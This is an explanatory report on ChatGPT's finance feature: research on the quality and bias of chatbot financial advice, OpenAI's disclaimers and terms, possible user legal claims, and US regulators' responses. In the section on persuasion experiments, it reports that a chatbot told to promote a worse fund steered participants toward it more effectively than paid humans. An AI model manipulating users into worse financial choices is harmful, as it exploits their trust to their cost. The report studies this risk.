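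When Which? asked for the best savings rates in 2026, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist. It also referred someone looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The tools did better on simpler requests, such as tips for paying off debt.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes would matter less to Americans. For example, when asked about travel insurance, it described US practice without checking where the user lived. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search on. Google objected that 15 questions were too few. One answer scoring zero instead of full marks would lower the total by almost seven points, so the eight-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT could come from one or two bad answers.

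Linking accounts would not prevent most of these errors, because tax limits and savings rates are not in a user's transactions. Linked accounts also give ChatGPT more numbers to miscalculate, as it did in OpenAI's sample savings plan.

### How one answer about risk shapes a portfolio

Ross and Lo gave each model a client profile with facts such as age, income, savings, investment horizon and risk tolerance, then asked it to build a portfolio from 20 products. They fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to find out how much each fact contributed to the recommendation.

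To measure how far the advice depended on a few facts, the researchers squared each fact's share of the total influence and added up the results. The sum would be 0.1 if ten facts mattered equally (10 × 0.1²) and 1 if only one fact mattered. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78. In most of the models, risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the influence, and income hardly mattered. The largest GPT-5.4 model weighed the facts more evenly.

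Letting the models search the web produced more diversified portfolios. But in the GPT-5.4 family, it also made different clients' portfolios more alike, perhaps because the searches led the models to the same popular products.

These results are relevant to an adviser's duty of care. They also suggest that linked accounts may improve investment advice less than users expect, because ChatGPT could display someone's income and debts correctly and still base its suggested portfolio mainly on whether they described themselves as cautious.

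This problem is worse because people don't describe their attitude to risk consistently. In a US government survey, 41% of people who answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009 chose a different one of the four possible answers the second time. Bakshi and colleagues had seven models advise 800 of these households twice, changing only the answer about risk.

Among households whose answer had changed, GPT-6.1 Sol changed the recommended share of stocks by an average of 32 percentage points, or about $26,000 on an $80,000 portfolio. GPT-6 Luna changed it by almost 35 points. Chance and wording explain little of the difference. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the recommendations differed by only 1 point for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.5 for GPT-6 Luna. The changes also stayed about the same size when the researchers reworded the prompt, for example by having the client write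 in the first person.

Some of the movement may have been appropriate, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and could have changed people's attitudes. However, the researchers found similar swings using a European study that had asked people twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Advice was least stable for younger clients, with an average swing of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 points for those 60 and over.

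Warning the models that people often change their answer reduced the swings in most of them. But with the warning, the models on average advised clients who had refused all financial risk to put 22% of their money in stocks, up from 4%.

A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, a client gave a different answer from last time and, when asked, said it was a mistake. The question cut the average change in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed a real change of mind. Actual users would reply less clearly, and the researchers supplied the question themselves. But ChatGPT could do something similar by comparing a new answer with its financial memories. This would also fit the SEC staff's 2017 guidance to robo-advisers.

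### What the advice would do over a lifetime

Choukhmane and colleagues asked a demographically balanced sample of Americans to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated people's lives with realistic wages, job losses and market returns. At each age, they took a prompt from a survey respondent in a similar position to the simulated person, inserted that person's figures, and had the simulated person follow GPT-5.2's advice.

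The simulated people behaved largely as economists generally recommend. Virtually all of them had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little financial wealth at any age. Nearly all the simulated people invested in the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and they reduced the share of stocks in their portfolios after 45.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 advised people who lost a job to cut their spending sharply, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. It also recommended spending too little in retirement, tended to give round numbers and did not rebalance portfolios as markets moved. A more detailed prompt that mentioned lifetime planning and the user's best interest improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing. OpenAI could supply some of that detail automatically from linked accounts.

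GPT-5.2 also recommended fewer stocks to women than to men. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in diversified stock funds came from differences in what men and women had written, and the other third came from the label alone. Simulated people who followed advice based on men's prompts had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who followed advice based on women's. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

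### Which companies chatbots recommend

Chatbots can favour some companies even when nobody pays for the recommendation. Crosman (2026), in *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*, reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended the fintech Mercury far more often than licensed financial institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Federal deposit insurance covers money at an insured bank, so the protection of a fintech's customers depends on where the company places their deposits. The finding may not apply when a household asks ChatGPT about a savings account.

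An earlier study, *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), found that the most recommended bank differed between models. Citibank made up almost 17% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's bank recommendations, while GPT-4o named Ally Bank most often, at just under 10%. Both models are now old, but the difference suggests that by updating ChatGPT, OpenAI could change which banks benefit.

American Banker's *Do you know what Gen AI is saying about your bank?* described an AIVO Journal study in which four chatbots, including ChatGPT, gave varying answers to basic questions about banks and changed them after further prompts.

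These preferences probably stem partly from the sources chatbots use. The consultancy Bain & Company found that AI assistants answering banking questions relied on comparison websites as well as the banks' own sites, and that customer reviews and forums also influenced their recommendations. Some comparison sites earn money from the companies they list, so ChatGPT could repeat a paid ranking without OpenAI being paid or knowing about it. This would probably not count as abusive steering, but the user could still end up with a worse account.

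### What people say about relying on AI

Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice vary widely, probably because surveys count different things. Choukhmane and colleagues cite 2025 surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power in which around half of British and American adults said they had used it for financial guidance. Fewer people rely on it regularly. In a Which? survey reported by UKTN (2025), about one in six British AI users said they "always or often" relied on it for financial advice.

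The most detailed survey comes from *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's main regulator of consumer finance. The survey covered 5,026 adults with a bank account. Of those who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% used AI to help. Use was highest among people reviewing investments (20%) and lowest among those dealing with bills and subscriptions (7%).

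Of the adults surveyed, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. Using AI may build trust, or people who trust it may be more likely to try it.

News coverage of the review often cited a figure of 11 million British adults. This is an estimate of how many would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they have set, not how many use it now. It is based on the 20% of survey respondents who said they definitely or probably would. ChatGPT's finance feature is closer to a simpler service in the same survey, in which AI reviews a person's accounts and makes recommendations. Of the respondents, 36% were willing to use that service, or about 20 million people by the same arithmetic.

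Mills also found that only 40% of people correctly answered that they would have no formal route to compensation in Britain if they followed wrong advice from a general-purpose chatbot. The review classed 7% of adults as "over reliant", meaning they had little confidence in their ability to use AI but were relatively trusting of its answers. They may be most at risk from wrong answers that sound confident.

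### What people do when a chatbot advises them

Experiments show more reliance than the surveys suggest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund paid more than the other however the market performed.

The better choice was hard to see because each fund had one lower fee. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and takes 10% of the final value, while fund B charges $5 and takes 5%. Ignoring market returns, someone who invests $50 keeps $44.10 with A and $42.75 with B, while someone who invests $100 keeps $89.10 with A and $90.25 with B. A is better below $77 and B is better above it. Market returns do not change the ranking because they multiply both results by the same amount.

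The researchers gave some participants access to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini and instructed it to promote one of the funds. Compared with a group that had no advice, the share of participants choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken the effect.

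The researchers paid people without financial training a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The bank's chatbot persuaded more people than they did, by about 10 percentage points when promoting the better fund and almost 14 when promoting the worse one. Participants who worked as financial advisers did better than the untrained people but were still less persuasive than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Merkle, in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

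The experiment shows what a company could do with a chatbot, but there is no evidence that OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to promote particular funds. The experiment would still help an enforcer argue that people rely on chatbots when choosing financial products, which is one part of the reasonable-reliance test for abusive practices.

### Compared with human advice, or none

Many people who ask ChatGPT about money would not otherwise see a financial adviser. In Britain, only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. The lifetime simulation suggests that someone with no savings and no adviser would be better off following a chatbot's general advice. That study did not cover insurance, housing or managing credit, so it is weaker evidence for someone choosing between a debt consolidation loan and bankruptcy.

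Human advisers also make mistakes. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that professional advice is often expensive and can be poor or affected by conflicts of interest and misconduct. Some advisers put their own savings into the same costly products they recommend to clients, which suggests that they believe their bad advice is good. A rule that only requires advisers to disclose commissions would not protect clients from such advice.

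Human advisers tend to adjust too little for a client's risk tolerance, and chatbots tend to adjust too much. According to research that Bakshi and colleagues cite, human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, while one language model responded about three times as strongly as human advisers to stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that chatbots give worse advice overall, and they did not measure whether anyone lost money.

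The comparison also depends on what advice ChatGPT would replace. A user who leaves a careful fiduciary adviser loses someone with a legal duty to them and gains mainly convenience and a lower price, while a user who has been taking tips from social media gives up much less.

ChatGPT also differs from a human adviser in scale, which matters to regulators because a flaw in it can affect millions of people at once, not just one adviser's clients. If 1% of the 200 million people who ask it about money each month received a seriously wrong answer and a tenth of them acted on it, 200,000 people a month could be harmed. Both rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones. OpenAI could measure the first rate by having experts check a sample of real conversations, but to estimate the second it would also have to find out what users did next.

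## What do OpenAI's disclaimers say, and what do they achieve in law?

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT does not replace a professional, that its answers may be wrong, and that users are responsible for how they use them. These disclaimers help OpenAI most when a user sues for negligence, because the user usually has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. They help much less against regulators, who look at what the product does and the impression it gives. A user who loses a few thousand dollars by following a wrong answer has several possible claims, but probably none that is both strong and worth the cost of bringing.

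### What users agree to

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a fiduciary or a registered adviser, and states on its help page that the chatbot is not a tax preparer, broker-dealer or law firm. It describes the answers as "for informational and planning purposes only". It also tells users to consult a qualified professional before making decisions with legal, tax or investment consequences, which would include most decisions for which someone might link a brokerage account.

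In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI states that it does not provide financial or investment advice through "financial plugins" or a product called ChatGPT for Financial Services. The relevant section also mentions credit scores but does not name Finances in ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the whole feature counts as a financial plugin.

The general contract applies either way. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect in January:

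- Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice, and to check it before using it.
- OpenAI provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate.
- OpenAI's total liability is limited to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. OpenAI accepts no liability for indirect or consequential losses.
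- Disputes go to private arbitration, and users give up jury trials and class actions. They can still bring individual claims in a small claims court.

The limit on liability is therefore $100 for someone on the Free plan, $240 for someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, and $2,400 for someone who has paid $200 a month for a year.

Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days after they create an account or a change to the arbitration terms takes effect. Many people had used ChatGPT for years before the finance feature launched. Linking a bank account does not give them a new chance to opt out, even though they now have much more to lose from a wrong answer.

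OpenAI's terms forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, such as making decisions about their credit, housing or insurance. Read literally, this clause would stop users from acting on ChatGPT's plan for their own mortgage. OpenAI probably wrote it for lenders, landlords and employers. It was already in the terms in November 2023 (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*), long before ChatGPT could read a bank account. A court would be unlikely to apply the literal reading, since courts tend to interpret unclear consumer contracts against the company that wrote them.

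### Advice that requires a licence

OpenAI also has usage policies, which set out what people may not do with its models. These once named financial advice explicitly.

| Version | What OpenAI prohibited | Was financial advice named? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Offering tailored financial advice unless a qualified person reviews the information | Yes |
| October 2025 | Providing tailored advice that requires a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | No, the examples were legal and medical advice |
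| November 2026 | Building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | No |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) also required consumer products in the financial industry to carry a disclaimer about AI and its limitations. A start-up building something like the finance feature on OpenAI's models in 2023 would have needed a qualified person to review its tailored advice.

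The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies led several news outlets to report that ChatGPT would stop giving financial advice. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* traced the story to one mistaken report. David McSweeney, a search consultant, had found the restriction in an archived copy from March 2025 and read it as a rule for people who use ChatGPT's answers to advise someone else. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* described the changes as an attempt to limit liability for ChatGPT's output.

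OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) make McSweeney's reading explicit by referring to people who build or offer tools for others, so someone who asks about their own retirement account is no longer close to breaking the rule. This wording also weakens a threat that Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, raised in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). He thought OpenAI might countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user would have violated its terms by seeking the advice.

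The policy's new wording largely fits OpenAI, which built a tool that gives people tailored advice. The policy binds OpenAI's customers, not OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot breach it. But if ChatGPT's advice on funds and shares legally requires registration, OpenAI is doing what it prohibits its customers from doing. Finance professionals helped evaluate the feature, but OpenAI does not claim that anyone licensed reviews individual answers.

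OpenAI can avoid the inconsistency by arguing that none of the advice requires a licence. This is easy to defend for a grocery budget but much harder for an instruction to sell shares. In a negligence case, a user could also cite the 2023 policy as evidence that OpenAI knew the risks of tailored financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. OpenAI would answer that its models have improved greatly since then.

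### Rights that a contract cannot remove

A company cannot avoid being an investment adviser by denying that it is one, because the definition depends on what the company does. Courts have treated other professions similarly. According to Bloomberg Government, South Carolina's Supreme Court found in 2014 that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law, because it helped customers fill out forms with their own information. LegalZoom's terms also state that it is not a law firm, but that statement would not have protected it if it had advised customers on what to do.

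If OpenAI is an adviser, some of its disclaimers have no effect. Section 215 of the Advisers Act voids any contract term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. For example, the SEC said in its 2019 interpretation that an adviser's statement that it will not act as a fiduciary is inconsistent with the Act, no matter how sophisticated the client is. OpenAI's help page contains almost the same statement.

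Such a disclaimer could also be a violation in itself. The SEC objects to "hedge clauses", which limit an adviser's liability in ways that may lead clients to believe they have given up rights they still have. It said in 2019 that an adviser could rarely, if ever, use one with a retail client to disclaim liability that the law does not let the client waive. In 2022 Comprehensive Capital Management, an adviser with mostly retail clients, paid $50,000 to settle a case about its hedge clause. The SEC's 2024 case against Global Predictions also involved one.

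OpenAI's terms limit its liability only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Courts are more likely to enforce the clause with this wording, but an ordinary user can't learn from it which rights the law protects. Someone who has lost $4,000 and reads that OpenAI owes them at most $240 may decide not to pursue a claim. The SEC objects to hedge clauses because of this risk.

If OpenAI is not an investment adviser, Section 215 has no effect on the terms, and other law determines whether they are valid.

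### The impression the product gives

To decide whether a company has deceived people, the FTC looks at the overall impression the company gave them. Its 1983 policy statement on deception warned that fine print or a routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading claim. A federal appeals court applied the same approach in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006). The company had mailed people cheques for about $3.50, and anyone who cashed one was signed up for a monthly internet service. Fewer than 1% of the people billed ever logged on. The back of the cheque disclosed the sign-up, but the court still found the mailing deceptive.

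OpenAI's disclaimer is easier to find and understand than that one. OpenAI put it in ordinary type in the main text of the launch page. In the same sentence, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT can help people "feel more confident managing your finances". The page also quotes a customer who said ChatGPT helped him work out how to pay off his mortgage with a monthly plan he "could actually follow". In the sample savings plan, ChatGPT does not suggest that the user check the figures.

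The Next Web argued that the disclaimer accompanies a product "designed to feel like professional financial advice". That impression alone is not deception, because OpenAI expressly denies that ChatGPT is a professional. An enforcer would need to show that OpenAI conveyed a more specific misleading message, such as that ChatGPT's plans are accurate enough to follow without checking. The customer's statement and the sample plan would support that argument, but the disclaimer would give OpenAI a reasonable defence.

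DoNotPay made a stronger claim when it advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In a settlement that the FTC finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. OpenAI has been more careful, and it did test the finance feature before launch.

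### Do warnings change what people do?

Experiments suggest that a warning works better when it is about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

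General disclaimers do less to help people distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three measures, including a disclaimer and highlighting of the uncertain parts of an answer, on 400 people who used a language model to help solve logic problems and estimate quantities. The measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not make reliance more appropriate overall. A user who distrusts all of ChatGPT's answers equally would also ignore sound advice to pay off a high-interest credit card.

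The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is closer to the finance feature because it involved an investment decision. In that experiment, a warning about the bank's financial interest made no difference.

These results matter in law because both the FTC and the courts ask how a reasonable person would understand and use the product. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is some evidence that users knew the risk, but weak evidence that the notice changed their behaviour. OpenAI could help users and its own defence more by having ChatGPT identify which part of an answer is uncertain and what to check before acting on it. This would require the model to detect when its answers are uncertain, and mistakes to which it assigned high confidence would still carry no specific warning.

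### How courts have treated chatbot errors

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the most useful ruling for OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. One reason was that OpenAI had warned users about errors, both in its terms and in ChatGPT itself, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The journalist had checked the claim and did not believe it.

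The Georgia trial court's defamation ruling helps OpenAI less when a user believed the answer and acted on it. Journalists check claims as part of their job, while someone who links a retirement account may be using ChatGPT because they cannot afford an expert. Defamation also has its own rules, and the decision does not bind other courts.

A tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, reached the opposite result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. However, the chatbot was describing Air Canada's own policy, which customers would expect it to get right,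 whereas ChatGPT's users are asking about tax law or another company's product.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss negligence and product liability claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died after using the company's chatbot. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle. The case makes it easier to argue that a chatbot is a product, but product liability law mainly covers injury and property damage, not financial losses such as a tax bill.

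### A wrong answer about a retirement withdrawal

Suppose a 56-year-old Plus subscriber has just left a job and needs $40,000 from their former employer's retirement plan. They have linked the account to ChatGPT, which tells them to move the money to an individual retirement account (IRA) first and withdraw it from there, and that they will owe no penalty because they left the job after turning 55.

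That is wrong. US law generally adds a 10% tax to retirement withdrawals before age 59½. People who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 are exempt, but only for withdrawals from that employer's plan, not from an IRA. The user lost this exemption by moving the money first.

The user owes $4,000 in additional tax. If the whole withdrawal is taxed at 22%, they also owe $8,800 in ordinary income tax, but they would have owed that if they had taken the money directly from the plan. ChatGPT's mistake therefore cost them only the $4,000. The user could avoid the tax by putting the money back into an IRA within 60 days, but they may not discover the problem until they prepare their tax return the following spring. The IRS will collect from the user regardless of who gave the advice.

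Andrew Herzog, a financial planner, asked in The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice by Linking to Clients' Bank Accounts*, "If someone got bad advice, would they sue OpenAI?" Such a user could try several claims.

| Claim | Main obstacle | Possible recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | OpenAI did not promise accurate answers | At most $240 under the terms |
| Negligence or negligent misrepresentation | The user must show a duty of care and reasonable reliance | $4,000 if a court rejects the limit on liability, otherwise at most $240 |
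| State consumer protection law | The user must usually show that OpenAI misled people about the feature | A refund or damages, depending on the state |
| Advisers Act | The user must show that OpenAI is an investment adviser and broke the Act | Subscription fees, minus the value of the service received |
| State securities law | In many states, the user must show that OpenAI was unlawfully unregistered or committed fraud | Fees and interest, plus actual losses in a fraud case |

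Negligence is the most natural claim and the only one in the table likely to recover the full $4,000 without proof that OpenAI misled anyone. Its first difficulty is that courts often refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the parties have a special relationship. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that a bank owed a borrower no duty of care in handling his requests to change his mortgage. Professional advisers do owe their clients that duty, so the user would have to persuade the court that ChatGPT played a similar role.

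OpenAI would then argue that the user had agreed not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice and had ignored OpenAI's recommendation to consult someone before making a decision with tax consequences. The user could reply that ChatGPT had access to their account and age and gave a definite answer to a question that OpenAI invites people to ask. The conversation would be important evidence for both sides. If it included an instruction from ChatGPT to check with the plan's administrator, the claim would be very weak.

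A malpractice claim would be even harder. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that suing for malpractice requires "some kind of a contract" in which the other side agrees to give advice. He was discussing legal advice, but in its terms OpenAI also refuses to agree to give financial advice.

The limit on liability may not apply to every claim. California law, which governs the terms, does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In 2025 California's Supreme Court confirmed that this also prevents a company from capping damages for wilful injury. But a mistake about a tax exception would most likely count as ordinary negligence, for which companies can often limit their liability. OpenAI would also argue that the $4,000 is an indirect loss, for which the terms allow nothing.

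Users' rights under consumer protection law depend partly on their ChatGPT plan. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages, but only for people who buy or lease goods or services, which seems to exclude anyone on the Free plan. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act or the federal ban on abusive practices. ERISA allows participants in workplace plans to sue fiduciaries, but one answer about a withdrawal would probably not make OpenAI a fiduciary under the 1975 test.

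OpenAI's terms allow users to sue in small claims court, which is probably the most practical place to do so. In California, individuals can claim up to $12,500 there. A user would not need a lawyer but would still have to overcome the disclaimers. Before starting arbitration, a user must notify OpenAI and allow 60 days for an informal settlement.

The ban on class actions matters more if ChatGPT makes the same mistake for many people. If 10,000 users each lost $4,000, their total loss would be $40 million. Under the terms, each would have to bring an individual claim. If they all used the same law firm and filed at about the same time, the arbitration company would divide them into 200 batches of 50. If all 10,000 were Plus subscribers and won, the limit on liability would restrict their total compensation to at most $2.4 million. The FTC and state attorneys general have not agreed to OpenAI's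 terms, so they could bring one case over the whole problem.

### If a registered adviser had made the mistake

A client of a registered adviser would have a better claim for the same $4,000, mainly because nobody would dispute that the adviser owed them a duty. The SEC's 2019 interpretation applies that duty to advice about moving retirement savings to another account as well as advice about particular investments. The client could sue under state law for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and argue that it was reasonable to rely on the adviser because they were paying for advice. An adviser that tried to limit its liability to a year's fees would risk an SEC enforcement action.

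Neither an adviser's client nor a ChatGPT user can claim damages under the Advisers Act itself. Many advisers also require clients to arbitrate disputes, and some exclude tax advice from their services and tell clients to consult an accountant. Federal law does not generally require advisers to carry malpractice insurance, so a client who wins against a small firm may have trouble collecting.

The client would also find it easier to get the mistake corrected without suing. A registered adviser has a named compliance officer and must keep records of its advice and disclose certain disciplinary actions to future clients. A firm with a few hundred clients might well pay $4,000 to keep one of them and avoid a complaint to the SEC. OpenAI has little such reason to compensate one subscriber, and doing so might encourage thousands of others to ask.

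## How have regulators, lawmakers, advocates and advisers responded?

No US agency has ruled on the finance feature or publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law with it. Officials have paid more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making a purchase or placing a trade, than to chatbots that only give advice. Most of their responses so far are speeches and requests for information. The two most relevant to the finance feature are a letter from House Democrats to the SEC and a request that New York's DFS sent to the industry in December.

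| Who | Date in 2026 | Response | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management | 8 January and 3 February | Speeches | AI used by investment advisers and funds |
| New York's attorney general, for a group of states | 12 June | Subpoena to OpenAI | Advertising, consumer and health data, and other practices |
| Seven House Democrats | 23 June | Letter to the SEC | AI agents that trade |
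| Kaitlin Asrow, acting superintendent of DFS | 26 June | Conference remarks | AI agents that buy and borrow for consumers |
| 26 attorneys general | 23 September | Letter to Congress | Safety of the most advanced AI |
| DFS | 3 December | Request for information | AI agents in consumer finance |

### The SEC's open question

Daly's division oversees investment advisers, so his remarks are the closest thing to an SEC position. On 3 February he spoke to the board of the Investment Company Institute, the trade group for investment funds. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) lists the issues he left unresolved, including whether AI tools count as marketing or investment advice, whether they require registration, and who is responsible for the information they generate.

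Fund companies in Daly's audience are already regulated, so they mainly need these questions answered to know which rules apply to a chatbot they offer investors, whereas OpenAI needs to know whether the SEC regulates it at all.

Daly discussed tools that could tell investors about fees, strategies, redemptions and conflicts of interest, and called the legal questions they raise "solvable", according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that he compared AI with the algorithmic and quantitative models that advisers already use. The industry had dealt with concerns about those models through disclosures and accepted compliance practices.

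That comparison supports relying on existing law. It fits ChatGPT less well, because a firm can disclose the assumptions of a fixed formula more easily than it can describe the answers each user will get from a language model.

The law firm Cadwalader, in an analysis published by Mondaq, saw the speech as a sign of openness, not of imminent rule changes. It thought firms with concrete proposals might now be able to influence the rules. OpenAI could try this by requesting a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a practice the company describes. Other AI companies could learn what the staff expect from any conditions in the letter. But OpenAI would have to describe its advice in detail, and a refusal would leave it worse off than if it had never asked.

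In January, Daly said at a New York City Bar Association event that AI could help advisers decide how to vote their clients' shares, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about professionals who can recognize a bad recommendation. The finance feature also leaves the final decision to a person, but that person is often an amateur.

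### Other federal agencies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Those rules do not apply to OpenAI unless it becomes a broker. Earlier that year, FINRA, the SEC's investor education office and the association of state securities regulators issued a joint alert on AI and investment fraud. They also advised investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information. OpenAI gives users similar advice in its terms.

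The CFPB has issued no guidance on the finance feature and has cut back enforcement generally. The FTC has shown more interest in chatbots, but mostly in other risks. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. The FTC could use the same power to ask how OpenAI tests ChatGPT's financial answers and whether anyone pays to influence them.

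Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that the federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year. This may be changing. According to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), regulators are reportedly examining banks' policies on who is liable when an AI agent is involved, and whether those policies are unfair.

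The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives such as futures, has also asked the industry for its views. Its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach to financial agents that accounts for their risks, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### What House Democrats asked the SEC

Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the most detailed questions, in a letter of 23 June to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They wrote after some brokerages began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their trading accounts. These brokerages warn customers that they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents, or guarantee that the agents' output is accurate or suitable.

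The lawmakers worried that nobody might be responsible for a bad trade. A broker normally owes an individual investor certain duties when it recommends a security. If an outside AI agent makes the recommendation, the broker can say it only carried out the customer's order, and the AI company can say it is not a broker or adviser. The lawmakers wrote that AI developers have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

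They asked 13 questions about trading agents, but several apply to the finance feature as it works now.

| What the lawmakers asked | Does the issue arise while ChatGPT is read-only? |
|---|---|
| When must an AI agent or its developer register as an adviser or a broker? | Yes for advisers; for brokers, mainly if ChatGPT handles trades |
| Must the people providing an agent act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records? | Yes, if OpenAI is an adviser |
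| What rules limit a developer's use or sale of data about a customer's portfolio? | Yes |
| Has the SEC assessed the risk of agents acting on invented, outdated or manipulated information? | Yes, although the user has to act on the answer |
| Does using an outside agent reduce the broker's own duties? | No |
| Could agents with similar training all trade the same way? | To a lesser extent, because each user decides separately |

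The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. That proposal covered only brokers and registered advisers, so reviving it would do little about OpenAI unless the SEC also decided whether OpenAI must register.

The lawmakers requested written answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published a reply. The lawmakers belonged to the minority party, so they could not force the SEC to respond. An answer to the registration question would be the first official statement on whether a company like OpenAI can be an adviser. The lawmakers also asked whether Congress needs to pass new legislation, which suggests that they had not settled on a solution.

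### New York's request for information

New York has gone further than any federal agency in asking how AI companies make money from financial recommendations. Asrow gave her first public signal at a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference on 26 June. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as more people use AI. *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, a note by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, describes DFS as still working out how those protections should apply to agents that make purchases or arrange financing.

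DFS issued its request on 3 December. According to Faridi's *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight* (2026), it covers banks, fintech companies and AI developers. Faridi defines agentic AI as systems that take a consumer's instructions and complete multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Under that definition, the request might not cover a read-only feature. But DFS's examples, as reported in Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026), are broader and include consumers using agents to manage their finances and financial institutions using agents to give personalized advice.

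The questions fall into four areas, and each has an equivalent in the finance feature:

- **Use cases, benefits and risks:** what people ask ChatGPT to do with their accounts, and how often its advice is wrong.
- **Data use and training:** whether OpenAI trains models on bank data, which its terms leave partly unclear.
- **Agent actions and controls:** what ChatGPT may do without asking, a question that will matter more if it can open accounts or move money.
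- **Cybersecurity risks:** what a thief could learn or do after taking over a user's ChatGPT account.

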